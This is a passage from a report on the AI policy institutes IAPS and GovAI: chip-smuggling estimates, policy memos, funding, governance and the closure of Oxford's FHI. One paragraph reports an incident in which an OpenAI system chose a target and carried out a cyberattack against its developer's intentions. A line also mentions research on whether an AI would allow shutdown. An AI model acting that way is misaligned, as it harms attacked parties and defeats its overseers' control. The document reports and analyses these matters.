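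Rethink Priorities announced that it had launched IAPS. In its first months, IAPS largely published research that its staff had started under the old name. The oldest report on its website, *Deployment Corrections*, describes how AI companies can respond when they discover a risk in a model they have already released. According to *RP's AI Governance and Strategy team* (Aird, 2023), the team was already working on that subject in June, as well as on chip smuggling.

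### How the teams changed

| June 2023 | Launch statement | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute governance | Compute governance | Compute policy |
| China | International governance and China | International strategy |
| US regulation | AI regulation | Frontier security (the closest equivalent) |
| Practices of AI companies | No team of its own | No team of its own |

Only the work on company practices lost its team, and it had evidently merged with the work on regulation by May 2024. The launch statement lists three teams but then refers to "the above four areas", so IAPS probably started with a fourth and edited the page later. By May 2024 the regulation team was called "AI policy and standards", according to the EA Forum's reference entry *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. Shaun Ee, one of the three people who had worked on company practices, helped to direct it. Its work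 covered voluntary commitments by companies as well as standards and regulation, according to *Shaun Ee*, a short biography from the Federation of American Scientists.

The stated mission also changed slightly. In June the team said it aimed to reduce "catastrophic risks" from AI, and its China researcher, Oliver Guest, wrote mainly for decision-makers who already worried about such risks. The launch statement used only the word "risks". The change may have been only editorial, but it suited an institute that wanted to reach readers who did not share its founders' fears.

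IAPS had staff in San Francisco, Washington, London, Oxford and elsewhere, but did not say how many worked in Washington. Its mailing address in 2025 was in San Francisco.

At its launch, IAPS promised both deep research and quick briefings for decision-makers, whereas in June the team had put more weight on short pieces. The team had also said in June that much of its work was non-public, though it might share some on request. IAPS said at its launch that it did both public and non-public work, but didn't say how much of each. Outsiders can therefore judge only part of its output, and the private briefings may be the part officials use most.

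### The first report on chip smuggling

In October 2022 the United States banned exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the ban. A year later, *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) estimated how many banned chips smugglers could get into the country and suggested how to stop them.

They first looked at enforcement. BIS had about 550 staff, and around 240 of them worked on enforcing export controls. It stationed a few officers abroad to check that buyers were genuine and that chips had stayed where they were supposed to be. The officer in Singapore also covered Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam.

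Grunewald and Aird next looked for countries through which smugglers might move chips. The best places to buy would have plenty of legitimate demand for AI chips, weak rule of law and a government that was neutral or friendly towards China. The best places to ship from would have busy ports or cargo airports and already export a lot of electronics to China. They named ten likely countries, including Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates.

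They then modelled two smuggling operations, both set in 2025. The ranges are their 95% confidence intervals, and the last column shows how much less computing power smugglers would get per dollar than ordinary buyers.

| Operation | Chips smuggled in 2025 | Loss of performance per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many shell companies place small orders with distributors | 1,500 (10–190,000) | 20% |
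| A few real cloud companies order in bulk and send a large share to China | 14,000 (900–210,000) | 3% |

Their overall estimate was 5,500 chips, with a range of 150 to 200,000. It was lower than the figure for the cloud companies partly because they suspected large-scale smuggling was harder than it looked. They thought there was about a 20% chance of more than 25,000 chips. For comparison, a leading AI company at the time had exclusive use of tens of thousands. They thought only hundreds of banned chips would reach China in 2023.

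For their 2025 estimate, Grunewald and Aird assumed that people linked to the Chinese state would try to smuggle on a large scale and that the United States would take no new measures against them. They acknowledged that these assumptions made the estimate higher than their best guess of what would happen. But they had a good reason for the second assumption. Lowering the estimate in anticipation of new measures would have made those measures look unnecessary.

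The top of the range is more than a thousand times the bottom, so an official could not use the estimate to judge whether smuggling would be a minor problem or seriously weaken the ban. The recommendations did not depend much on the number, however. Grunewald and Aird made six and were confident about two of them, that BIS should keep a register of who owned controlled chips outside the United States and that Congress should give BIS more money, perhaps $50 million. They thought the other four, such as requiring licences for exports to likely transit countries, needed more study.

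The report still resembled Rethink Priorities' work in some ways. Like Cottier's study of language models, it was long and careful, with many explicit probabilities, and it had an appendix of computer code. But it made recommendations to a named agency and to Congress, and a congressional aide could get the two main ones from the opening summary alone.

Grunewald also helped Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an established defence think tank in Washington, write a paper based on the report. CNAS (2023) published it on 24 October, four days after Matsakis reported that the two institutes had been coordinating. In June the team had planned to work through contacts with more "mainstream credibility", and CNAS was one such contact.

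The second paper gave a 50% chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. This was over twice the IAPS report's median for 2025. The United States had extended the ban that month to weaker chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, which may explain part of the difference, and the rest shows how uncertain such estimates were.

### The 2025 estimate

By 2025 there was much more evidence. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper that CNAS published in June, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers had brought about 140,000 banned chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

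They relied on four kinds of evidence:

- **History.** Chinese companies and individuals had often evaded American export controls before, and few were punished.
- **Incentives.** American chips were better than the Chinese alternatives and easier to get in quantity. Of 22 notable AI models developed only in China, developers had trained just two on Chinese chips.
- **Journalism.** Reporters had found brokers who sold hundreds or thousands of chips at a time.
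- **Online listings.** A search of three Chinese websites found 132 offers of banned chips or of servers containing them.

One case in the news reports followed the method in the 2023 model fairly closely. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips for $120 million through a Malaysian broker. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address, then rented space in a local data centre in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect. The chips went on to China some weeks later.

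Grunewald and Fist estimated the total by dividing smuggling into two routes and breaking each into smaller quantities, such as the number of sellers and how many chips each sold in a year. They estimated these quantities from the published reports, weighted the routes by likelihood, and combined them. They concluded that smuggled chips probably made up about 10% of the AI-training computing power that China acquired in 2024, though the share could be anywhere from 1% to 40%.

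The paper makes a convincing case that smuggling had become a substantial business, but its estimate of the number of chips is much less certain. Grunewald and Fist used the news reports both as evidence of large-scale smuggling and as the basis for their model, so the model's result does not independently confirm the reports. They acknowledged that some of the online offers were probably fake. They also described their confidence inconsistently. In one place they wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips, and in another only that this was more likely than not, which fits their range better.

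Later investigators documented smaller quantities. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the price in the Malaysian case, that would buy fewer than 300 H100s. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Smugglers hide their shipments, so trade records are unlikely to reveal most of them. Still, the 140,000 figure is mostly an inference from what journalists' sources said, and it is better quoted with its range.

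Epoch AI, a research group that Rethink Priorities once sponsored, wrote that the 2023 prediction of larger-scale smuggling "appears to have been borne out". The prediction was right about the direction but far too low, since the 2025 estimate for 2024 was about 11 times the earlier median. Epoch also credited the prediction to CNAS without mentioning IAPS. Publishing with a better-known think tank helped the research reach people in Washington, but it did less to make IAPS known.

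The 2025 recommendations were more detailed than those of 2023. The proposed register of owners became a proposed rule requiring companies to notify BIS when they export or resell controlled chips. Under the recommendations, Congress would also give whistleblowers a share of the penalties, as it already did in securities law, and raise the bureau's budget from $191 million to the $313 million the White House had requested.

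Grunewald and Fist also proposed "location verification", a software feature that would let a chip's owner prove that the chip was not in China. BIS could require periodic proof as a condition of an export licence. It could then find out which chips had gone missing and who had sold them without relying on owners to tell the truth, as it would have to with a paper register.

### Memos for the White House and Congress

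In 2025 IAPS changed how it presented its work. Its 2023 work on China had been partly about safety agreements and unofficial diplomacy. Its 2025 submission to a US government consultation (IAPS (2025)) opened with American leadership in AI, which IAPS said was "under threat" because earlier export controls had been too weak. IAPS kept studying international coordination, but the submission's summary was about winning a competition.

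The new language suited an administration that cared more about competition with China than about catastrophic risk. But an official persuaded that America must stay ahead may be less willing to slow down for safety. IAPS evidently thought the two aims were compatible, as they often are on chip controls.

Most of IAPS's 2026 memos were about security. *After Mythos* (O'Brien, 2026), published on 14 May, responded to reports about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. According to Digital Watch's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns of frontier AI cybersecurity risks*, the memo asked the White House for a national security strategy on frontier AI. It recommended that the government help protect model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. It also recommended that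 the government watch more closely what adversaries were developing and share information with AI companies faster.

In June 2023, Joe O'Brien was one of the three people writing recommendations for AI companies. Three years later, O'Brien was writing for the White House about the same companies' models. This is perhaps the clearest example of how the team's readers had changed.

The memo built on "differential access", an idea IAPS had introduced in 2025. AI that finds weaknesses in software is useful to both attackers and defenders, so developers should try to get it to defenders first. Depending on the danger, they could promote access widely, manage it, or deny it by default. Even in the strictest case, IAPS wanted them to give defenders an advantage.

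IAPS's *Scaling Securely*, a later memo, set out what the executive branch should do over six months to prepare for sudden jumps in AI capabilities. Another memo covered an incident in which an OpenAI system chose a target and carried out a cyberattack on its own, against its developer's intentions. IAPS called the incident the first known case of its kind and listed questions for Congress to ask the whole industry. A third memo assessed a White House memorandum and a bill on "distillation attacks", in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers.

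IAPS continued to write for companies. One report proposed a common standard for reporting the risks of models that companies use internally, designed to fit new laws in California and New York as well as the EU's code of practice. In 2023 the team had recommended practices that companies could adopt voluntarily, but by 2026 some of the same advice concerned legal duties. Legislators made that change, and the team would have had to adapt to it even if it had not become IAPS.

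### Staff and fellows

Jenny Marron joined IAPS as director of policy and engagement in October 2024 and became executive director about a year later. She had worked at the White House National Security Council and the State Department. IAPS's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron as Executive Director* emphasised her experience in foreign policy, national security and "bipartisan engagement". The team that Aird described in 2023 had little such experience.

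IAPS's new leader came from government, but most of the other senior posts went to people who had built the team at Rethink Priorities. Peter Wildeford became chief strategy officer, Amanda El-Dakhakhni took charge of compute policy, Zoe Williams became managing director, and Renan Araujo ran the fellowship and other programmes.

The new name plausibly helped to recruit Marron, but she arrived a year after the launch, when AI policy was attracting many more people from government. Nobody has said whether she would have turned down the old team.

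In its review of the year, IAPS (2025) reported 10 new staff, nearly as many as its whole team in June 2023. It gave no figure for departures, so the net increase was probably smaller. IAPS published eight major reports that year.

The fellowship grew from 12 people in 2024 to 29 in 2025, when IAPS chose from more than 5,600 applicants. It accepted about one applicant in 190, a rate close to GovAI's. As with GovAI, the number of applicants mostly reflects how popular the field had become. IAPS did not need a new name to run a fellowship, since Rethink Priorities had also hosted fellows, but a name with "AI policy" in it must have made the programme easier to find.

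### Influence on policy

IAPS claimed influence on three measures in 2025. The first was the Trump administration's July AI Action Plan. IAPS wrote that the plan's provisions on location verification and research priorities reflected its recommendations.

In the plan, the White House did tell the Commerce Department, its own science office and the National Security Council to "explore" using location verification to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls Creative Enforcement* (2025). The plan came out about six weeks after Grunewald and Fist's paper. But CNAS had published that paper, and members of Congress from both parties already had a chip security bill, so officials could have got the idea from any of them. Officials also asked agencies only to explore the idea, whereas Grunewald and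 Fist wanted some licences to require proof of location.

The other two measures were bills. IAPS said that the Chip Security Act incorporated its research on location verification, and that the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act incorporated its research on rewards for whistleblowers. Both bills contain ideas that IAPS promoted, but Grunewald and Fist noted that senators had introduced a whistleblower bill in April 2025, two months before their paper came out. IAPS's researchers may have suggested the idea earlier or in private, but there is no public record of this, and no legislator's account of either bill's origins is available.

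Location verification also has critics. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large Washington think tank, pointed out that the draft Chip Security Act did not explain what would happen if users faked a chip's location or broke into the secure part of the hardware. It also warned that badly designed controls could make other countries trust American technology less. If smugglers can defeat the feature, it would be of limited use against the best-organised groups, which matter most.

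There is clearer evidence that IAPS reached a wider audience than the team had in 2022, when its most important reader was a single grantmaker. The institute counted more than 40 media appearances in 2025, including in *The Economist* and *The New York Times*, and Wildeford discussed artificial general intelligence on *The Daily Show*. It also replied to several US government consultations, held briefings in Washington, and organised a panel the day after the AI Action Plan came out.

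On its main subject, though, government policy partly moved the other way. On 13 January 2026 the Trump administration set out terms for selling Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips to China. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, published within three days, explained that an exporter would have to certify that its sales of a chip model to China were less than half its American sales of that model. IAPS thought that even with this limit the chips would "dramatically improve China's capabilities", and that the enforcement was weak. It later studied the likely effects of the sales and whether private auditors could help police exports.

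In November 2026, IAPS was still asking for action on gaps in the chip rules and their enforcement. Its home page also featured a proposal to control remote access to chips, since a Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre abroad instead of smuggling chips.

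## Sponsors, boards and funders after the separations, 2021–2026

Neither team became a separate charity when it left its host. GovAI left Oxford in 2021 but legally belonged to Effective Ventures until 15 November 2024, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025). IAPS still belonged to Rethink Priorities in April 2026, and there has been no public sign of a change since.

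| Part of independence | GovAI, 2021 to November 2024 | GovAI since November 2024 | IAPS since 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who employs the staff | Effective Ventures | GovAI's own American and British entities | Rethink Priorities |
| Who holds the money | Effective Ventures | GovAI | Rethink Priorities |
| Whose board has authority | Effective Ventures' trustees | GovAI's board | Rethink Priorities' board |
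| Who sets the research agenda | GovAI | GovAI | IAPS |
| Whose name is on the work | GovAI | GovAI | IAPS, sometimes with a partner |

GovAI set up its policy team, expanded its fellowship and published *Frontier AI Regulation* while it still had a sponsor, so legal independence cannot have caused any of these. GovAI had needed a host that would let it hire and raise money, and Effective Ventures evidently allowed both.

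### GovAI's three years with a sponsor

GovAI called the sponsorship temporary and said it operated independently of Effective Ventures' other projects. There is no public report of the trustees overruling GovAI. In early 2023 Effective Ventures adopted a written scheme setting out which powers the trustees delegated to the head of each project. This presumably clarified Garfinkel's authority as director.

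The sponsor, Effective Ventures, listed among its main risks bad publicity from an inquiry by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. It had hired public relations consultants after the FTX Foundation became insolvent. In 2022 it bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, as a conference venue. It sold the house for £6 million in November 2025, after writing £8.6 million off its value.

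In June 2024 Effective Ventures' free reserves, the money not tied up in property or set aside for a particular purpose, were £1.3 million in deficit. GovAI then had about £1.1 million there in a restricted fund, which Effective Ventures could use only for GovAI's work, so the sponsor's troubles probably threatened GovAI's reputation more than its budget.

GovAI still had to pay for administration. According to its report for 2023, it spent $3.9 million that year, including $2.5 million on staff and contractors and $1.1 million (28%) on overheads. Its sponsor, Effective Ventures, charged projects for central services based on use, but GovAI did not say how much of the $1.1 million went to Effective Ventures. At Rethink Priorities, operations and management made up about a third of the cost of a new researcher, though the two organisations may have counted different things.

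### Leaving Effective Ventures

In November 2023 Effective Ventures' trustees decided to turn all their projects into independent organisations, and expected to close the charity afterwards. GovAI would have had to leave even if it had wanted to stay. It had intended since 2021 to become a charity but had not yet done so, and it announced its plan to leave in 2024 only after the trustees' decision. Most likely GovAI would have left eventually anyway, and the sponsor determined only when. Two better-known projects took longer to leave, the research group Forethought until February 2025 and the careers charity 80,000 Hours until a month later.

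GovAI set up a charity in the United States and a non-profit company in Britain that the American charity controls. GovAI said it completed the move without disrupting its programmes. It had expected independence to make it easier to work in several countries, and within a year it opened a London office and started a Washington fellowship. But it also had much more money by then, and a sponsored project could probably have done both.

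More importantly, the advisory board became a board of directors with legal authority over GovAI, and Allan Dafoe and Ajeya Cotra left the board. GovAI thanked both for their service and did not cite conflicts of interest as the reason, but their departure meant that no employee of DeepMind or Open Philanthropy now helped oversee GovAI.

GovAI vetted dozens of candidates for the new board before inviting Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh to join Toby Ord, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Both newcomers were well qualified, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had shown he was willing to criticise an institution he had worked for. But three of the five directors had worked with GovAI or its old host, FHI, which is a lot for a board meant to give an outside view. Ding had written one of the Oxford team's best-known reports, Ó hÉigeartaigh had been an administrator at FHI, and Ord had been a philosopher there.

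The British company's three board members are Ord and two GovAI employees. Employees cannot easily supervise their own director, so most of the oversight has to come from the American board.

GovAI's spending rose to $6.07 million in 2024, with about 13% going to contractors, including lawyers. In 2025 it spent $11.9 million, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), with about a fifth going to premises and equipment, including fitting out the London office. It also completed its first audit and hired a general counsel. Its new director of operations, Abraham Rowe, had been chief operating officer of Rethink Priorities, IAPS's sponsor. At GovAI he ran the administration that a sponsor had once handled.

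### The legal position of IAPS

IAPS calls itself a fiscally sponsored project, but its sponsor's accounts suggest a closer relationship. Rethink Priorities' *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025), which covers 2024, lists sponsored projects such as Apollo Research and Epoch separately from "core programs" such as animal welfare. The core programs include $1.5 million for "AI Governance & Strategy", which is presumably IAPS's money. IAPS is also missing from the list of sponsored projects in the organisation's 2023 tax filing, which the charity database Impala reproduces in *Rethink Priorities*.

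Rethink Priorities legally owned both the sponsored projects' money and the AI money, and had the final say over their use, an authority that accountants call "variance power". But when it calculated how much it had available for general spending over the next year, it subtracted only the sponsored projects' money, reasoning that the core programs were its own main activities. In the accounts, IAPS therefore looks more like a department of Rethink Priorities than a sponsored project. Rethink Priorities still had to respect donors' restrictions, so it could not have spent the $1.5 million in AI money on unrelated work such as shrimp research.

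Open Philanthropy recorded its grants under IAPS's name from January 2024. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund named IAPS as the grantee and Rethink Priorities only as the receiving charity. This fits the idea that the team took a new name partly to make fundraising easier.

IAPS has also become financially important to its sponsor, Rethink Priorities. IAPS's largest grant, awarded in April 2025, averages about $5.8 million a year, compared with Rethink Priorities' total revenue of $20.6 million in 2024. A board is unlikely to interfere lightly with a project that brings in so much money, which gives IAPS some practical protection, but IAPS has no right to overrule the board if they disagree.

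In IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* (2025), Marron described new staff, fellows and policy work but did not mention a plan to form a separate charity. IAPS may have little reason to form one, since it would then have to build an operations department, as GovAI did.

### Who paid

Open Philanthropy was by far the largest known funder of both teams. These are its main grants to them from 2022 to April 2025:

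| Date | Recipient | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Rethink Priorities, for AI governance | $2.7 million |
| May 2023 | GovAI | $3 million |
| January 2024 | IAPS | $2.9 million |
| April 2024 | IAPS | $0.8 million |
| October 2024 | GovAI | $2.5 million |
| November 2024 | GovAI | $1 million, in two grants |
| February 2025 | GovAI | $3.4 million, in two grants |
| April 2025 | IAPS | $11.5 million, over two years |

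The 2022 figure comes from Matsakis. The GovAI figures come from Open Philanthropy's list, which also includes $70,000 in small grants for a research assistant and a workshop on compute. The final entry comes from Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* (2025). Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who provide most of Open Philanthropy's money.

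Some of these amounts may not be final, because Open Philanthropy sometimes changes a grant after announcing it. An earlier version of its page on the May 2023 grant to GovAI gives $1.5 million. By July 2024 the amount had doubled to $3 million, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)* (2023). The increase came while GovAI was preparing to leave its sponsor, and another $3.5 million followed within about a month of its departure. A new charity needs money before it can take on staff contracts and a lease, so the donor's support may have mattered as much to the exit as the legal work.

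IAPS received about $15.3 million from Open Philanthropy between January 2024 and April 2025. GovAI received about $9.9 million between May 2023 and February 2025, although it was older, larger and, by the end, legally independent. Open Philanthropy was clearly willing to fund IAPS even though it had stayed with a sponsor.

IAPS had few other large donors. Longterm Wiki lists a $183,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024, and its page *General support of The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* lists another $572,000 from the fund in 2025, including $300,000 in matching money. Open Philanthropy therefore supplied about 95% of IAPS's recorded grant money. The true share is probably a little lower, because these records leave out gifts from individuals.

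GovAI's dependence is harder to measure because it did not publish how much each funder gave. In its report for 2023 it named the Waking Up Foundation, the Fickel Family Foundation and an anonymous donor alongside Open Philanthropy, and it received more than $100,000 in small gifts. The next year it added Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and Frank Batten IV. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave again in 2025.

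GovAI spent about $21.9 million from 2023 to 2025, so the $9.9 million from Open Philanthropy would cover 45% of that. The donor's actual share was probably higher, because the list of grants ends in February 2025 and GovAI had said in 2024 that it expected a new commitment from Open Philanthropy to cover most of its expenses for two years. Some of the rest must have come from other donors, but nobody outside GovAI and its funders can tell how much.

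### The criticism of 2023

In October 2023 Matsakis reported that several well-funded AI think tanks had recently appeared in Washington, most with links to effective altruism. She wrote that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models. It had funded Rethink Priorities, CNAS and the Center for AI Safety, which had just registered its first federal lobbyist. She also cited Politico's reporting on the growing influence of groups linked to effective altruism on AI policy in the United States and Britain.

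Matsakis argued that these groups might differ on details but belonged to "the same broad ideological tradition", whose main concern was that AI could displace humans as the most powerful entities on the planet. She thought there were good arguments against making that the main focus of AI policy, and that lawmakers needed to hear from people outside that tradition.

Her point about a single funder fits IAPS better than it fits some of her other examples. Eric Gastfriend was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation himself, and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, led by Daniel Colson, had started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. But Gastfriend had co-founded an effective altruism group at Harvard, and Colson had once been active in the movement. Her evidence is therefore stronger for a shared movement than for a shared funder.

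Matsakis did not mention GovAI, but much of the criticism applied to it. At the time, Open Philanthropy was GovAI's largest donor and provided most of its sponsor's funding, and an Open Philanthropy employee sat on GovAI's advisory board. Effective Ventures in turn granted about £609,000 to Rethink Priorities, IAPS's sponsor, in the two years to June 2025. Effective Ventures often passes on money from other donors, so these grants may not reflect its own choices, but they show how closely connected the institutions around the two teams were.

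Officials can mistake connected organisations for independent ones. IAPS and CNAS shared a funder, coordinated their work and published research on chip smuggling by the same person. An official who heard the same recommendation from both should not have counted it as two separate opinions, though these ties do not make the research wrong.

### How far the replies answer it

IAPS did not respond to Matsakis's request for comment. The only sources for its side of the argument, and GovAI's, are their general statements about money and independence and what they have done since.

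Both teams refuse money from companies. This is a sensible rule for organisations that study how to regulate AI companies, and it addresses the fear that industry might buy favourable research. It does not address Matsakis's concern about a philanthropist and a movement. If anything, it makes the teams more dependent on philanthropists by ruling out another source of money.

Accounts of IAPS's other funders also differ. IAPS says all its money comes from non-profit philanthropic organisations and individuals, while Longterm Wiki lists "allied governments" among its funders in 2025. Given the wiki's mistake about the founding date, IAPS's own account is more likely to be right, unless IAPS changed its policy.

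Both teams also say that they will not accept money that might compromise their independence, and the terms of their grants partly support this claim. In 2022, Open Philanthropy commissioned much of the research done by the AI team that later took the name IAPS. The first two grants to IAPS paid for salaries and running costs, and the much larger 2025 grant was for general support, as was most of GovAI's recent funding. A general support grant does not specify what researchers must study, so IAPS has more formal control over its agenda than it had under its old name.

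But a funder can influence a field without giving instructions, by choosing which organisations grow. IAPS's largest grant runs for two years, and its leaders will know what kind of work persuaded Open Philanthropy to support them. The teams may also sincerely agree with their funder, since many of their staff came from the same movement. Matsakis complained that people with similar views dominate the discussion, and the teams' control over their own agendas therefore does little to address her complaint. It does answer the charge that Open Philanthropy dictates their research, but she did not make that charge.

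More donors would be a better answer, and GovAI has at least acknowledged the need. In 2024 it said it had relied on a small number of funders and expected to hire a full-time fundraiser that year. In 2025 it again said it expected to hire one that year. GovAI did not mention a fundraiser among the new staff in its report for 2025, or repeat the aim of finding a wider range of donors in its plans for 2026.

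Several of the donors GovAI did find come from the same circle. Effective Ventures sponsored Longview Philanthropy as well as GovAI, and Jaan Tallinn, who funds much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving, has supported GovAI since 2021. Their gifts would help GovAI survive if Open Philanthropy withdrew, but would do less to satisfy someone who thinks AI policy depends too much on one group of people.

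IAPS had made even less progress, judging by its recorded grants. At the end of 2025 it asked readers of its annual review to donate, but individual gifts would have to be very large to make much difference beside $11.5 million.

It may be difficult to find other large donors for this work. Epoch AI also began under Rethink Priorities' sponsorship and is now an independent non-profit, but it still received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in October 2026. Unlike GovAI and IAPS, it publishes the donor and amount of every gift of $70,000 or more. GovAI and IAPS could do the same without finding new donors, and readers could then judge how dependent they are on their largest donors.

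## What happened to similar research that stayed in universities

FHI is the closest guide to what might have happened to GovAI if it had stayed at Oxford. From late 2021 the two groups worked in the same building, Trajan House, and had the same main donor. FHI shrank and closed while GovAI grew. But other university groups that worked on AI or the long-term future fared differently from FHI.

| Group | Part of the university | Years | Main readers |
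| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FHI | Faculty of Philosophy, Oxford | 2005–2024 | Academics, the public and some officials |
| Global Priorities Institute | Faculty of Philosophy, Oxford | 2018–2025 | Academics |
| Institute for Ethics in AI | Faculty of Philosophy, Oxford | Since 2021 | Academics and the public |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | School of Foreign Service, Georgetown | Since 2019 | US officials |
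| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Oxford Martin School | Began after GovAI left | Officials and international bodies |

### FHI's last three years

FHI stayed in touch with government for a time after GovAI left. In 2021 its staff helped to write *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks, and a minister praised it in a speech. Toby Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office. Sandberg adds that several junior researchers went on secondment to government to advise on technology policy. So Oxford's employees could do much the same kind of policy work as GovAI's, at least while FHI still had enough staff.

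The freeze hurt FHI's administration as well as its research, because it made anyone who left hard to replace. Tanya Singh, who ran much of FHI's operations and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left in June 2022. According to Ough, the faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. When ChatGPT came out that November, three months after GovAI had set up its policy team, FHI could not freely recruit or raise money, and it had lost the ability to update its own website earlier that year.

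For a few months in 2022, it seemed that new money might rescue FHI. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was planning to give large sums to work on the long-term future, and FHI staff were among the many people from Trajan House who visited his team in the Bahamas. His business collapsed that autumn. The scandal also hurt GovAI's sponsor, Effective Ventures, but GovAI could continue hiring.

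FHI then lost its director for much of 2023. In January, Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996, along with an apology, because he had heard that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him while it investigated, and forbade him to contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. Staff told Ough that when they asked about the institute's future, the university would not discuss it because it was a matter for the director. In August the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. By then he had been away for about seven months, during which the British government announced its AI safety summit and was looking for specialists.

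Senior staff considered keeping Bostrom as head of research and appointing a chief executive to manage the institute. This would have dealt with the main complaint in Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter, but it did not happen. The proposed move to the Faculty of Physics did not happen either. FHI staff suspected the philosophers of sabotaging it, but nobody has published evidence of this.

In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the contracts of the Future of Humanity Institute's remaining staff, according to the institute's closing statement. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher there, learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker came to his desk and asked for his computer back. The institute closed on 16 April.

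Oxford gave no public reason for closing FHI. A spokesperson told the student newspaper Cherwell that the university had taken "the difficult decision" to close the institute and thanked its researchers (*Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*). Bostrom says the university told him privately that it did not have the operational capacity to manage the institute. He says he asked whether the email had played any part and was told it had not. Oxford has not contradicted his account.

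Lack of capacity is a believable but incomplete reason. FHI itself had complained for years that the faculty's office could not keep up with it. But FHI was much smaller in 2024 than at its peak, donors had been willing to pay for administrators, and the faculty went on supporting two other research institutes. The faculty presumably had capacity for some such groups and chose not to use it for FHI.

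The freeze began more than two years before the email came to light, so the email could only have added to FHI's troubles. At a farewell gathering, Ord said FHI's closure had been "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to close it. That seems right, and it limits what anyone can infer about GovAI. If GovAI had stayed, it would have been subject to the freeze, but it might have avoided some of the damage from a scandal about another group's director.

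Bostrom later wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020. Closing it then would have forced its teams to find new hosts while they still had their staff. GovAI in effect did this a year later, when it had about ten core members, a reputation and donors ready to follow it. FHI's senior staff stayed at Oxford, and by 2023 they had far less to take to a new host.

### Two neighbours in the same faculty

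The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) also belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. It began in 2018 with the aim of using philosophy, economics and psychology to study how people can do the most good. Open Philanthropy supported it. Ough calls it "less zany" than FHI.

The record of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is some evidence that the faculty could accommodate researchers who were not philosophers. In an undated job advertisement for GPI, *Senior Research Fellow in Economics*, the faculty partnered with Oxford's Department of Economics to offer economists four-year contracts, longer than FHI's usual two or three years. Sandberg had found it nearly impossible to arrange senior appointments for people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. The two accounts do not quite conflict, because GPI's posts were for experienced postdoctoral researchers, not professors. But they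 suggest that an outsider was easier to appoint when a recognised department could vouch for the work.

The Global Priorities Institute's work was also easier for a university to recognise as academic. It published widely in peer-reviewed journals, held 20 academic workshops and ran a training programme for young economists. The alumni destinations it lists for that programme are all universities, including Stanford, MIT and Zurich, whereas GovAI's fellows often went on to companies, think tanks and government.

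Little of GPI's research on AI was meant for officials. GPI lists 13 philosophical works on risks from AI and, judging by their titles, only two were mainly about policy. One was a submission to a UN body. Markus Anderljung and Lennart Heim of GovAI helped write the other, which was about how society could adapt to advanced AI. Most of the rest were about questions such as whether an AI system would let people shut it down. We can therefore learn from GPI that the faculty found FHI's outlook acceptable in a more academic form, but little about whether it would have tolerated a policy team.

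Despite its academic respectability, GPI closed at the end of July 2025, 15 months after FHI, and gave no reason. The cause may have been money, departures or the university. Because the cause is unknown, GPI's closure doesn't show that the faculty brought down both institutes, or that FHI would have lasted if it had behaved better.

Some of GPI's work has since moved to another university. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher who wrote many of its papers, now leads a new group in a centre for the philosophy of science at the London School of Economics (LSE). LSE advertised two posts, each funded for four years, in *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)*. The main requirements were a doctorate and the ability to publish in top philosophy journals. A university remains an obvious place to work for researchers who want to write for other philosophers.

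The Institute for Ethics in AI, which the faculty launched during FHI's freeze, has outlasted FHI. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who helped set it up, described it as "based in one of the great departments of philosophy in the world" when it announced its move to Oxford's new humanities centre. Its director in 2026 was Edward Harcourt, who works on the boundary between ethics and the philosophy of mind, according to Oxford University's *Professor Edward Harcourt*.

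### Policy research at Georgetown

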